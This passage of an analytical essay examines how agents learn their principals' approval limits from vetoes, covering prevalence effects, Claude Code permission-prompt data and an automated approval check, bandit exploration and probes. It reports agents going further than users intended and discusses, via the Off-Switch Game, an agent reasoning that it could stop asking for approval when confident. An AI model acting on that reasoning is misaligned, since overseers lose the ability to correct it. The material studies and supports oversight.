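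Their explanation is that people try to stay consistent, but what they track depends on whether they get feedback. Suppose someone misjudges 10% of blue dots and 10% of purple ones. When 50 of 100 dots are blue, she makes five errors of each kind. When only ten are blue, she misses one blue dot and wrongly calls nine purple dots blue. With feedback, she sees that nine of her ten errors are false alarms, so she says "blue" less often. Without feedback, she sees only that she now says "blue" 18 times in 100 instead of 50, so she may suspect that she has become too strict and start saying it more.

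A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, with similar results, except that people who had first done the task with feedback showed no widening afterwards. They seem to have kept the cautious standard that feedback had taught them. Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, examined this carry-over. After a run with feedback in which disease was rare, people were on average more reluctant to report disease in the next run, while a run in which it was common made them readier to report it.

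The pattern is less reliable without feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells while the share of such cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Caruso and colleagues describe the same result in other practical tasks, where taking feedback away removes the leniency but does not reliably make people stricter.

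It is hard to say which way the purchasing manager would move, because her feedback resembles neither condition. She may not learn that she approved a bad order until weeks later, and because the firm never buys a machine she vetoes, she learns that a veto was wrong only if somebody complains. Lyu, Levari and colleagues note that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown. In a mammography task described by Caruso and colleagues, feedback that exaggerated the readers' misses made them too ready to report cancer. A manager who hears mostly about bad purchases might likewise grow stricter, and one who hears mostly from frustrated staff might grow more lenient.

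Unlike the participants, she also knows roughly how good the agent is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that people who know a target is rare can show the low-prevalence effect without any feedback. They also say that people widen a category most reliably when it has no clear standard, as with "blue" or "unethical". The manager might therefore become stricter about $9,000 orders, because she has never settled on a limit, but still approve an invoice from a supplier that does not exist.

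### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The best evidence from a deployed AI product comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A verdict on a plan can therefore carry about five times as much information as a verdict on a prompt.

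The difference shows that a high approval rate in one part of a product does not necessarily mean that its users have stopped rejecting proposals. It does not measure inattention, because most commands are routine and deserve approval, and a user may reject a plan simply to get a revised one.

To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that received the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed six that they had refused.

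The decline over a session fits the fourth premise, and there were too many testers for chance to explain the low overall figure. But tiredness or a wish to finish would produce the same decline. To isolate the effect of rarity, Anthropic would have needed a second group that saw dangerous commands often, and it reports none. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to read closely than a programmer whose own files were at risk. And Anthropic published the results to justify a product change that replaces the human approver, so it had an interest in human approvers doing badly.

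The figures also don't show that training on vetoes made vetoes rare. Users may have approved nearly all commands from the start because nearly all were harmless. They have also exempted many commands from review, and those commands produce no verdict. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

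The automated check now gives many of the verdicts that users once gave. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approval only if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The check's success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer, so on this evidence it does not deteriorate in the way the fourth premise describes.

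The check has a different weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. So the check errs mainly about what the user would accept, which her own verdicts used to show. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. The experiment with the testers suggests that careful review may be scarce, but it doesn't suggest that the check is better than a careful reviewer.

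### Vetoes meant to teach

So far the manager has vetoed only orders she objects to, but if she knows that the agent learns from her vetoes, she may also veto an acceptable order to improve later ones. Suppose the agent proposes a $9,000 machine that she would be content to buy, at a net benefit to the firm of $500. She suspects that the agent could find cheaper suppliers. If her veto loses the firm that $500 but leads the agent to save $200 on each of the next ten orders, the firm is $1,500 better off. An agent that assumes she vetoes only orders above her limit will then estimate that limit too low.

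A veto has a larger effect when vetoes are rare, because an unexpected verdict changes the agent's estimate of what its principal would reject much more than an expected one does. A well-trained agent is rarely vetoed, so a single veto can easily steer or mislead it.

Economists have studied the extreme case, in which the person giving the verdicts wants to mislead. Suppose a seller offers a service to one buyer in each of two months. The buyer values it at either $4 or $10 a month, with equal probability, and only he knows which. The best fixed price is $10, which earns the seller an average of $10 over the two months. A seller who hopes to learn could charge $10 in the first month and cut the price to $4 if the buyer refuses. If the buyer thinks only of the current month, this earns an average of $12. But a buyer who looks ahead and values the service at $10 gains nothing by paying $10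 twice and gains $6 by refusing once and then paying $4, so he refuses, and the seller earns only $4 in total.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call the general result the No Learning Theorem. If a buyer is strategic and patient and his valuation stays fixed, no policy of adjusting prices to his behaviour earns the seller more than always charging the best fixed price. The seller can make the buyer reveal his valuation, but only by giving up at least as much as the information is worth. Sellers can learn profitably from buyers who are short-sighted or who care less about the future than the seller does.

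The theorem applies poorly to an agent that really serves its principal. The buyer hides his valuation because the seller would use it against him, whereas the manager usually gains when the agent knows what she wants. Albert and colleagues also argue that pricing is an exception. They study a broad class of games with random payoffs, in which one party sets a policy and the other responds with private knowledge of its own interests. The probability that the first party can profit from learning approaches one as the second party's number of possible types grows.

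The theorem applies better when the reviewer and the principal are different people. An assistant standing in for the manager may want fewer orders to check, so he vetoes the long ones until the agent stops sending them. Albert and colleagues also mention the ratchet effect, in which a worker produces less than he could because good results would bring a more demanding schedule. Similarly, a manager might refuse a $9,900 order she would have accepted on its own, because she fears that approving it would bring many more like it.

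### Several explanations for one veto rate

A firm that sees its veto rate fall would like to know why. If π is the share of submitted orders that the principal does not want, H the share of those that the reviewer vetoes and F the share of acceptable orders that she vetoes, then

veto rate = π·H + (1 − π)·F.

The firm observes only the left-hand side. π changes when the agent improves its proposals, but it also changes when the principal starts to want something different, even if the orders stay the same. The reviewer's attention and strictness affect H and F. The table shows some possibilities for 1,000 orders.

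| What has happened | Unwanted orders submitted | Vetoes | Unwanted orders carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the manager catches 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The agent proposes better orders | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The manager's limit rises | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The manager catches only 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| The agent makes no mistakes, but the manager has become stricter | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Her limit falls and she catches only 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

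The middle four rows all have a veto rate of 2%, but the number of unwanted orders that go out ranges from 0 to 80. In the last row, the veto rate is still 8%, as it was at the start, because the effects of a tighter limit and poorer attention on the rate cancel out. Even so, six times as many unwanted orders go out as before.

Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the August figure was 97%, so the reported rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. These figures are consistent with several explanations. The agent may have proposed better commands, users may have come to want it to do more, or they may have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic may also have counted differently the second time.

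The agent knows which orders it sent, so if the veto rate falls while the orders stay the same, it can rule out better proposals as the cause. To find out whether the manager's limit has risen or she is paying less attention, it would need her verdicts on orders of different sizes. Suppose she used to veto 50% of $10,000 orders and now vetoes 25%. Either her limit has risen to about $11,100, or she now reads only half the orders and approves the rest unread. A $20,000 order would help distinguish the two, because she would almost certainly veto it if her limit had risen, but would veto it only half the time if she were reading half the orders. Absurd orders can therefore show whether she is reading, even though they teach the agent nothing about her limit. Planted test items rely on the same idea, but an agent that has learned to avoid vetoes doesn't send her such orders.

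If the reviewer reads only half the orders but the agent assumes she reads them all, it will overestimate her limit. Orders of $6,520 drew vetoes 3% of the time when she read every order, but would now draw them only 1.5% of the time. The agent would then put her limit at about $10,700 instead of $10,000, and might start sending larger orders, half of which she wouldn't read. Even if the agent accounted for the skipped orders, it would need about 7,000 verdicts to locate the limit to within $100, twice as many as when she read everything.

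A stricter reviewer is even harder to tell from a principal who has changed her mind, because both veto more orders at every size near the limit. Showing the manager an order she approved last year could reveal that her verdict has changed, but not whether it changed because the firm has less money or because she has grown used to smaller orders. She may not know either, since the students who called purple dots blue did so even after a warning. The firm would have to look at evidence other than her verdicts, such as its budget, much as Weingast and Moran looked at the senators' political leanings instead of counting their hearings.

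## Exploration: how many uncertain proposals to keep making

A firm can check its budget to see whether a manager's limit has moved, but the purchasing agent may have only her verdicts. If it submits only orders it expects to pass, it may not learn of a higher limit for years. It therefore has to explore by submitting some orders that look worse than the alternatives, so that her verdicts on them will improve its later choices. Most of these orders really are worse, so too much exploration wastes the firm's money and the manager's time.

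Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines like those in Rothschild's model of a seller.

### Three ways to explore

In the earlier lock-in example, the agent stopped submitting large orders after one early veto. A small order was always worth 1 to the firm, while a large one was worth 3 if the manager accepted it and −1 if she vetoed it. A lenient manager accepted 80% of large orders and a strict one 20%.

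The simplest remedy is random exploration. The agent submits whichever order size looks better, except in a fixed share of cases, say 5%, when it submits the other size. With a strict manager, a large order is worth 1.2 less than a small one on average, so exploration lowers the average value per order by 0.06 for as long as it continues.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) method gives each option a score and picks the highest. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common version is

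score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Here t is the number of orders so far and n is how many of them were of that kind. On this scale a small order is worth 0.5, and a large one is worth 0.8 on average with a lenient manager and 0.2 with a strict one. If the manager vetoes the first large order, the average payoff for large orders is 0, but at t = 2 the bonus is 1.18, so the agent tries another. An option's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it and grows slowly while the agent doesn't.

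In Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for medical trials, the agent picks a type of manager at random before each order, using the probabilities it currently assigns to each type, and does what would be best for that type. After the early veto, it assigned a 27% probability to the manager being lenient, so it would submit another large order with that probability. If vetoes of large orders came to outnumber acceptances by four, it would submit about one in every 170 large orders.

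### Why these methods notice changes late

Researchers designed UCB and Thompson sampling for an unchanging world, where a good learner should try bad options less and less. Suppose the agent uses UCB, the manager is strict, and the agent already knows what small orders are worth. The agent submits a large order whenever the score for large orders exceeds 0.5. The average payoff of large orders settles near 0.2, so their score drops to 0.5 when √(2 ln t / n) = 0.3, which gives n ≈ 22 ln t.

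The agent therefore submits about 154 large orders among its first 1,000, but only 51 more by the 10,000th order and another 51 by the 100,000th. Around the 10,000th order, it submits a large one about every 450 orders, or every nine weeks at 50 orders a week. Around the 100,000th, the gap is about 4,500 orders. If the manager became lenient during one of these gaps, the agent could not find out until it next submitted a large order.

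In general, these methods try a bad option about log T times in T rounds. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, explain why this is damaging when payoffs change. A good statistical test needs roughly log T new observations of an option to detect that its payoff has changed. UCB tries a bad option so rarely that collecting these observations takes a number of rounds proportional to T. The loss then also grows in proportion to T, as it would for a learner that never learned.

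No cleverer algorithm can avoid this conflict completely. Researchers measure an algorithm by its regret, the amount by which it earns less than someone who always knows the best option. Garivier and Moulines proved in 2011 that low regret in a fixed world forces high regret in some changing one. In the form given by Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, for any algorithm and any fixed world there is another world with at most two changes in which

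regret (changing world) ≥ C · T / regret (fixed world),

where C is a constant. Leaving constants aside, an algorithm whose regret over 10,000 orders is ln 10,000, or about 9, in the fixed world can lose about 1,090 in the changing one. An algorithm that accepts a regret of 100 in the fixed world faces a minimum of only 100 in the other.

If the agent submits 205 large orders among 10,000 to the strict manager, there is at least one unbroken run of about 48 small orders. If the manager becomes lenient at the start of that run and strict again at the end, the agent sees the same verdicts as if she had never changed, so it behaves the same way and loses 1.2 on every order in the run. Submitting fewer large orders would save money if she stayed strict, but it would leave longer runs.

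Besson and colleagues mention two settings where an algorithm can escape the conflict. In one, every option changes at once, so the learner can detect the change from the options it already uses regularly. In the other, payoffs can only fall. A manager whose limit could only tighten would fit this second case, because her vetoes would reveal any change that mattered. The agent needs extra exploration mainly to discover that she has started to accept something she used to refuse.

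### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is to try every option at some minimum rate, however badly it has done. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) adds this to UCB in a method called Monitored UCB (M-UCB). For a fixed share of the time, the algorithm works through all the options in turn, and otherwise it follows UCB. It also keeps a window of each option's latest payoffs and compares the total for the newer half with that for the older half. If the two totals differ by more than a threshold, it discards its whole record and starts again.

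More forced exploration adds regret but shortens the delay before the algorithm detects a change. Cao and colleagues prove a regret bound in which these two effects balance when the share of rounds spent on forced exploration is proportional to √(number of changes × number of options / T), where T is the total number of rounds. In their experiments on a public Yahoo dataset, their algorithm, M-UCB, had at least 50% less regret than the best existing method they tested.

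To set that share, a developer has to know in advance how many changes will come, but nobody knows how often the purchasing agent's manager will change her mind. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a low share and raising it after each change the algorithm detects. During the k-th stable period, the share of forced exploration is proportional to √(k × number of options × log T / T). If the constant is 1, an agent with two kinds of order and 10,000 orders to place tries both kinds once every 47 orders at first, and once every 33 after detecting one change.

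Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, instead lower the exploration rate for as long as they detect no change. The gap between rounds of exploration grows with the square root of the time since the last detected change, and detecting a new change restarts the schedule. With two kinds of order and their tuning parameter set to 1, the rounds begin at orders 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The gap is about 20 orders near the 100th order and 200 near the 10,000th.

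| Method | Share of forced exploration | Must the developer know the number of changes? |
|---|---|---|
| M-UCB | Constant | Yes |
| Detection-augmented bandits | Rises after each detected change | No |
| Diminishing exploration | Falls until the next detected change | No |

All three methods guarantee that regret grows no faster than √(number of options × number of stable periods × T × log T). Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a factor of about √(log T).

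These guarantees hold only if changes are large enough and far enough apart, conditions that are hard to meet with a single manager. If the acceptance rate for large orders rises from 20% to 80%, the formula in Cao and colleagues' paper gives a window of about 640 verdicts on each kind of order. An agent that submitted one large order in every 47 orders would need about 30,000 orders to fill the window for large orders. The methods may work with much less evidence than the proofs require. In one simulation, M-UCB with diminishing exploration had the lowest regret of the methods compared, although its window was too short for the guarantee.

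A falling rate also suits principals less well if their preferences change over time. If the manager's budget changes every April, eleven months without a change are no reason to explore less, and the agent would explore least just before the next change.

### A rule for the exploration rate

A simpler calculation gives a rate that a firm could use. Suppose a share e of the agent's orders explores, and each exploratory order costs c on average. Preference shifts arrive at a rate of r per order. Until the agent notices a shift, it loses L on each order, and it needs m exploratory verdicts to notice. Collecting m verdicts takes m/e orders, so each shift costs Lm/e. The average cost per order is

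ec + rLm/e.

The derivative with respect to e is c − rLm/e², which is zero at

e = √(rLm/c).

In the running example, c and L are both 1.2, because a large order earns 1.2 less than a small one when the manager is strict and 1.2 more when she is lenient. If it takes three verdicts to detect a shift, and she shifts once every 5,000 orders, or about every two years, then e = √(3/5,000) = 0.0245. About one order in 41 should be exploratory.

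The agent then detects a shift after about 122 orders, or two and a half weeks. It loses 0.059 per order, half from exploration and half from the delay. An agent that never explored would lose 1.2 per order throughout every lenient period. If she were lenient half the time, its average loss would be 0.6 per order, about ten times as much.

Because of the square root, the firm needs only twice as much exploration when shifts come four times as often. Exploring at twice or half the best rate raises the total cost by only 25%. The firm therefore needs only a rough idea of how often the manager changes her mind.

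If the manager becomes strict while the agent is submitting large orders, ordinary vetoes reveal the change within a few orders, so r should include only shifts that ordinary verdicts would miss. If half the shifts would be missed, the exploration rate falls to one order in 58.

Three verdicts are also rather weak evidence. When a manager has become more lenient, the verdicts on three large orders raise the odds of the new belief over the old one by a factor of about 12, on average. Reaching the ratio of 1,000 used earlier for detecting shifts takes about eight verdicts, which raises the rate to one order in 25.

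With no shifts, r is zero and so is the best steady rate. The agent should still explore at first, as UCB and Thompson sampling do, but it can eventually stop, because only the possibility that the principal will change justifies exploring permanently.

Exploration also raises the agent's veto rate. A strict manager vetoes 80% of exploratory orders, so if one order in 41 is exploratory, the rate rises by about two percentage points. A firm that judged its agent by the veto rate alone would count this as a fault, and a heavy penalty for vetoes would discourage exploration just as it discouraged binary search. The firm could prevent both problems by marking exploratory orders and leaving them out of the score and the reward.

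### Why some exploration should be random

A real agent withholds many kinds of order and must choose which ones to try. It learns most from verdicts it cannot predict, which seems to favor orders near where it believes the boundary between approval and veto lies. But the agent relies on its beliefs to judge which verdicts it can predict, and those beliefs may be out of date.

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data*, studied this problem in learners that can request only a limited number of labels while the data change. Such learners usually request labels for the cases they are least sure of. Most of these lie close to the boundary, so the learner can miss a change further away. The paper's remedy is to randomize the choice so that any case might be labeled, though uncertain cases are still labeled more often. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021),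 in *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget*, use the randomized strategy in their system and warn that a learner with too strict a threshold might never detect a change far from the boundary.

Suppose the purchasing agent is 98% sure that the manager will refuse second-hand machines, because she vetoed several when the firm had no way to inspect them. The firm then hires an engineer who can inspect them, and the manager would now gladly approve second-hand machines to save money. An agent that explores only by proposing new machines priced close to $10,000 can locate her spending limit precisely without discovering that she would now accept second-hand ones. It also needs to propose an occasional order that it is confident she would refuse.

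The agent already gets verdicts on everything it submits, so random exploration matters most for the orders it holds back. An approval gate differs in this way from the data streams that Zliobaite and colleagues studied, where the learner must request every label from a limited supply, whichever side of the decision boundary the example falls on.

However, random orders yield few verdicts on each kind of order. If one order in 41 is exploratory, and a fifth of those are random choices among ten kinds that the agent normally withholds, each kind gets one trial every 2,050 orders. Three verdicts on second-hand machines would take more than two years, by which time the manager may have changed her mind again. The agent can do better by grouping kinds of order whose verdicts are likely to change together. An engineer who can inspect second-hand machines can probably inspect second-hand vehicles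 too, so approval of either would be a reason to try both.

### What exploration cost in hiring and film recommendations

Employers face a similar problem, because they learn whether an applicant is good enough to hire only by interviewing them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses data on 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

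The researchers trained two algorithms on the interviews from 2016 and 2017, then let each choose among the later applicants. The supervised algorithm chose those with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm used UCB, so it gave a bonus to applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in its data. Both algorithms updated after every 100 applicants.

The company would have hired an estimated 32% of the people the supervised algorithm chose to interview and 27% of those the exploring algorithm chose. Exploration therefore led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews, though both algorithms did far better than the recruiters. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of the exploring algorithm's choices, compared with 4.2% of the supervised algorithm's and 9.4% of the recruiters'.

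Nobody knows how the uninterviewed applicants would have done, so Li, Raymond and Bergman estimated these yields using the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. For the same reason, the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also picked, and neither showed any sign of learning during the 16 months.

To see what would happen if applicants changed, the researchers simulated a steady rise in one group's quality during 2018, until the company would have hired every member. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised algorithm, which eventually caught up but lagged most when it had seldom selected from the improving group. In simulations where a group got worse, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of its members once it had detected the decline.

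The square-root rule predicts this pattern. Exploration made results slightly worse in the real data, where no large change was visible, and clearly better in the simulation, where a large change was certain. But few real changes are as extreme as a group whose members all become worth hiring, so the simulation is better evidence that exploration helps than of how much it helps.

The people who receive exploratory proposals may also object to them. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes a study in which more than 600 people looked for a film to watch, using a panel of five recommendations. The system filled zero to five of the slots with random films, depending on the group. One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With three or more, ratings fell and people clicked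 on fewer recommendations, so the system had less to learn from.

Two random films in five is a much higher rate than one order in 41, which is encouraging. But a person can ignore a bad film and pick another from the same panel, whereas the manager has to rule on each order. The study also covered only one search, so it doesn't show whether people would still tolerate random films after a year. The agent could copy the panel's main advantage by submitting an exploratory order with an ordinary one for the same need, so that vetoing one would not leave the firm without a machine.

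### Reviewers' time and approved mistakes

At 50 orders a week, exploring with one order in 41 gives the manager about one extra difficult decision a week. If she spends ten minutes on it, the burden is modest. At the same rate, a programmer who sees 200 permission prompts a day would get about five exploratory ones, which is more of a nuisance, especially if several arrive during the same task.

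That time is useful only if the reviewer reads the proposal. A manager who reads half the orders and approves the rest unread gives the agent less information, which raises m and seems to favor more exploration, but she also lets more bad orders through, which raises c and favors less. Exploration at this rate probably won't make her more attentive, because about 2% of the orders she sees would be exploratory ones she doesn't want, and people in the visual search experiments missed many targets when they were nearly that rare.

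The more serious objection is that the reviewer will approve some mistakes. Exploration does less harm when she is reliable, because she vetoes most of the bad orders. Suppose 80% of exploratory orders are ones the manager doesn't want, and each unwanted order that goes out costs the firm $2,000. If she catches 80% of them, the expected harm per exploratory order is $320. If she catches 20%, it is $1,280. When this harm makes up most of c, the fourfold increase halves the best rate of exploration.

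Some actions are too harmful to explore at any useful rate. The testers in Anthropic's coding study approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so an agent that explored with real commands of that kind would sooner or later destroy somebody's work. It could instead test commands in a copy of the system or ask a question, neither of which would delete real files. Even the purchasing agent should explore only with orders that the firm could cancel or return.

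### Whether ordinary variety is enough

Some firms may not need to explore deliberately, because their normal business already includes enough unusual cases. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2019) proves that, for a choice between two options, an algorithm that always picks the one that looks best can learn about as quickly as possible if its cases vary enough. The paper also proposes an algorithm that starts without exploring and begins to explore only if the data show that it is failing to learn.

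The broken boiler and the florist's strong market provided variety of this kind. But the proof assumes that the relationship between cases and payoffs stays fixed, so it does not show that ordinary variety would reveal a preference shift in time. The variety may also decline if staff stop making unusual requests or a filter holds those requests back.

A firm can check this by counting the orders the agent submits even though it expects the manager to refuse them. If ordinary needs already produce one such order in 41, and these orders cover the kinds the agent normally withholds, it doesn't need to add any under the square-root rule. If they produce only one in 200, the agent should add enough to reach one in 41.

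### When a proposer sees no value in a veto

An agent that is sure of its manager's wishes has no reason to explore, and it may have no reason to let her veto its orders either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the second problem using a robot that can take an action at once, give it up, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person knows her own wishes and acts on them, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is better whenever she might choose differently from the robot.

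For the purchasing agent, waiting means submitting an order for approval. Let U be what the order is worth to the manager. If the agent submits it, she approves it only when U is positive, so the expected value is the average of max(U, 0). Without her, the agent can only place the order or drop it, whichever is better on average. The value of her veto is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose an order is worth $500 if the principal wants it and −$1,500 if she doesn't. The value of her veto depends on how sure the agent is that she wants the order.

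| Agent's confidence that she wants the order | Best result without asking | Result with her approval or veto | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 (drops the order) | $300 | $300 |
| 90% | $300 | $450 | $150 |
| 99% | $480 | $495 | $15 |
| 100% | $500 | $500 | $0 |

If her time costs $20 per order, an agent that is 99% sure would do better, by its own estimate, to place the order without asking. Asking would be worth even less if she might veto a good order by mistake.

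The calculation is correct if the agent's confidence is justified, but a long record of approvals can make the agent overconfident. Suppose the manager's preferences have changed and she now wants only 90% of such orders. Her veto is now worth $150 per order, but the agent still values it at $15. If the agent acted on that estimate and stopped asking, it would also stop receiving the verdicts that could correct the estimate.

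An agent that allows for preference shifts cannot stay 99% sure without new evidence. If shifts happen on average once every 5,000 orders, and the agent has had no informative verdict for 1,000 orders, there is an 18% chance that the manager's wishes have shifted. If she would want only half of these orders after a shift, the agent's confidence should fall to about 90%, and by its own calculation it should keep asking.

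## Probes: proposals and questions meant to find the boundary

An agent that keeps asking can also choose what to ask about. A probe is a proposal or question it puts to the reviewer mainly to learn where the boundary is.

Whether the $12,000 order is a probe depends on its purpose. If it replaces the broken boiler, it is a sincere but risky proposal, because the firm needs the boiler. An exploratory order also meets a real request, but a probe doesn't have to. The agent can ask about a machine that nobody has requested, or about an order that nobody could place.

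An attempt to get more approved can look just like a probe until the manager vetoes it. In the earlier logistic example, she vetoes an $11,500 order about 82% of the time, so an agent that submits it five times has a 63% chance of at least one approval, because her verdicts are inconsistent. If she vetoes it four times and approves it once, an agent that is probing counts all five verdicts, which suggest that her limit is below $11,500, while an agent that is trying to get more approved places the order and ignores the vetoes.

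### Five designs

| Design | Example | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live probe | A real order above the limit the agent believes in | A higher limit | Whether she read the order before approving it |
| Labelled probe | The same order, marked as a test of her limit | A higher limit, with her attention on the question | How she judges when nothing alerts her |
| Hypothetical case | An imaginary order that nobody can place | Her view of cases too costly or harmful to try | Whether she would decide the same way with real money |
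| Repeat | Last year's order, mixed in with new ones | A change in her verdicts | The reason for the change |
| Planted item | An invoice from a supplier that does not exist | Whether she catches bad orders | Where her limit lies |

Live probes differ from exploratory orders mainly in purpose, so the evidence from hiring and film recommendations applies to them too. Probes work badly if they are too close to the old limit. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a $10,000 limit has risen to $15,000. The manager approves a $10,500 order 38% of the time even if the limit hasn't changed, so an approval multiplies the odds of the higher limit by only 2.6. An approval at $12,500 multiplies those odds by about 12.

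People respond differently to a test when it is labeled as one, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs U.S. airport checkpoints, found by accident. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the federal government's audit office, describes secret tests in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Screeners did worse when TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports where local staff had been running it. TSA was still looking for the causes, but its officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at one small airport had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize.

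If the screeners did recognize the testers, the local tests were in effect labelled and overstated everyday performance. A firm that wants to know whether its manager is paying attention should therefore avoid labelling its tests. Labels help if the firm wants to know her limit, because she is more likely to think about a question she knows is a test.

### Hypothetical cases

Some actions are too harmful to try even once, but a reviewer can safely judge imagined versions of them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this called ReQueST. The system first builds a model of its environment from recorded behaviour and uses it to invent new sequences of behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system trains several reward models on the labels. The system repeats this cycle and acts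 only once the user is satisfied.

To choose each question, ReQueST looks for the imagined sequence τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) scores how useful the labels would be, p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first favours behaviour on which the reward models disagree, such as a $9,000 order that five models of the manager rate differently. The second favours behaviour the models rate highest, since a mistake there would lead the system to pursue the wrong thing. The third favours behaviour the models rate lowest, to check that they identify unsafe behaviour correctly. The fourth favours behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before.

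In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap and was then tested from a starting point close to it. Methods that asked only about real behaviour learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST visited no unsafe positions while learning the rewards, but it classified all of them correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The set-up favoured asking about imagined cases, because agents hardly ever reached the trap during training. A purchasing agent that keeps a wide margin is in much the same situation, because it rarely gets near the manager's limit.

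How realistic the questions should be depended on the task. In the navigation task, the system needed to be free to ask about positions it could not easily reach. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic questions worked best, partly because strange ones can be hard to interpret. Similarly, a manager may have no useful opinion about buying a $40,000 microscope for the accounts department.

Simulated users gave all of these labels, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena and, in one version, avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to predict what would happen next. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the system and drawing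 a curve to rate each moment. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than a standard method, and most of those were contractors' slips while exploring. Removing the recordings that contained unsafe acts made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

These experiments show that a person can judge imagined behaviour well enough to train an agent, but not that people can predict their own decisions. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractor what to reward and that being near the edge was bad, whereas the purchasing manager would have to work out for herself what she would accept.

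### Old proposals shown again

When the veto rate falls, showing the manager some old orders again helps the firm tell how much of the fall comes from the agent and how much from her. Suppose she vetoed 8% of orders last January and vetoes 3% now. The firm mixes an unmarked sample of last January's orders with the current ones. If she again vetoes 8% of the old orders, her verdicts haven't changed and the agent's orders have improved. If she vetoes only 3% of them, the whole fall comes from her. If she vetoes 5%, three points of the fall come from her and two from the agent.

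A random sample of old orders would have to be large, because the margin of error with 100 orders is about five percentage points. Old orders near her limit are more useful. Suppose the firm repeats twenty $10,000 orders, ten of which she vetoed the first time. If her limit has risen to about $11,100, she will now veto about five. If her limit hasn't changed, she would veto five or fewer only about 2% of the time. The firm would have to cancel any repeats she approves, or it would buy the same machines twice.

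*DeepDrummer* (Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design for a program that learns a listener's taste in drum loops. Each of 25 people rated 80 loops as liked or disliked while the program learned. The researchers worried that people might become more generous during the session, which would raise ratings even if the program learned nothing, so they added a second phase. In it, each person rated 30 loops from the untrained program and 30 from the trained one, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which. People liked 37% of the untrained program's loops and about 54% of the trained program's.

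The same people rated both groups at the same time, so a change in their standards can't explain the gap. To measure such a change, a firm also needs the reviewer's original verdicts, which an approval log normally contains.

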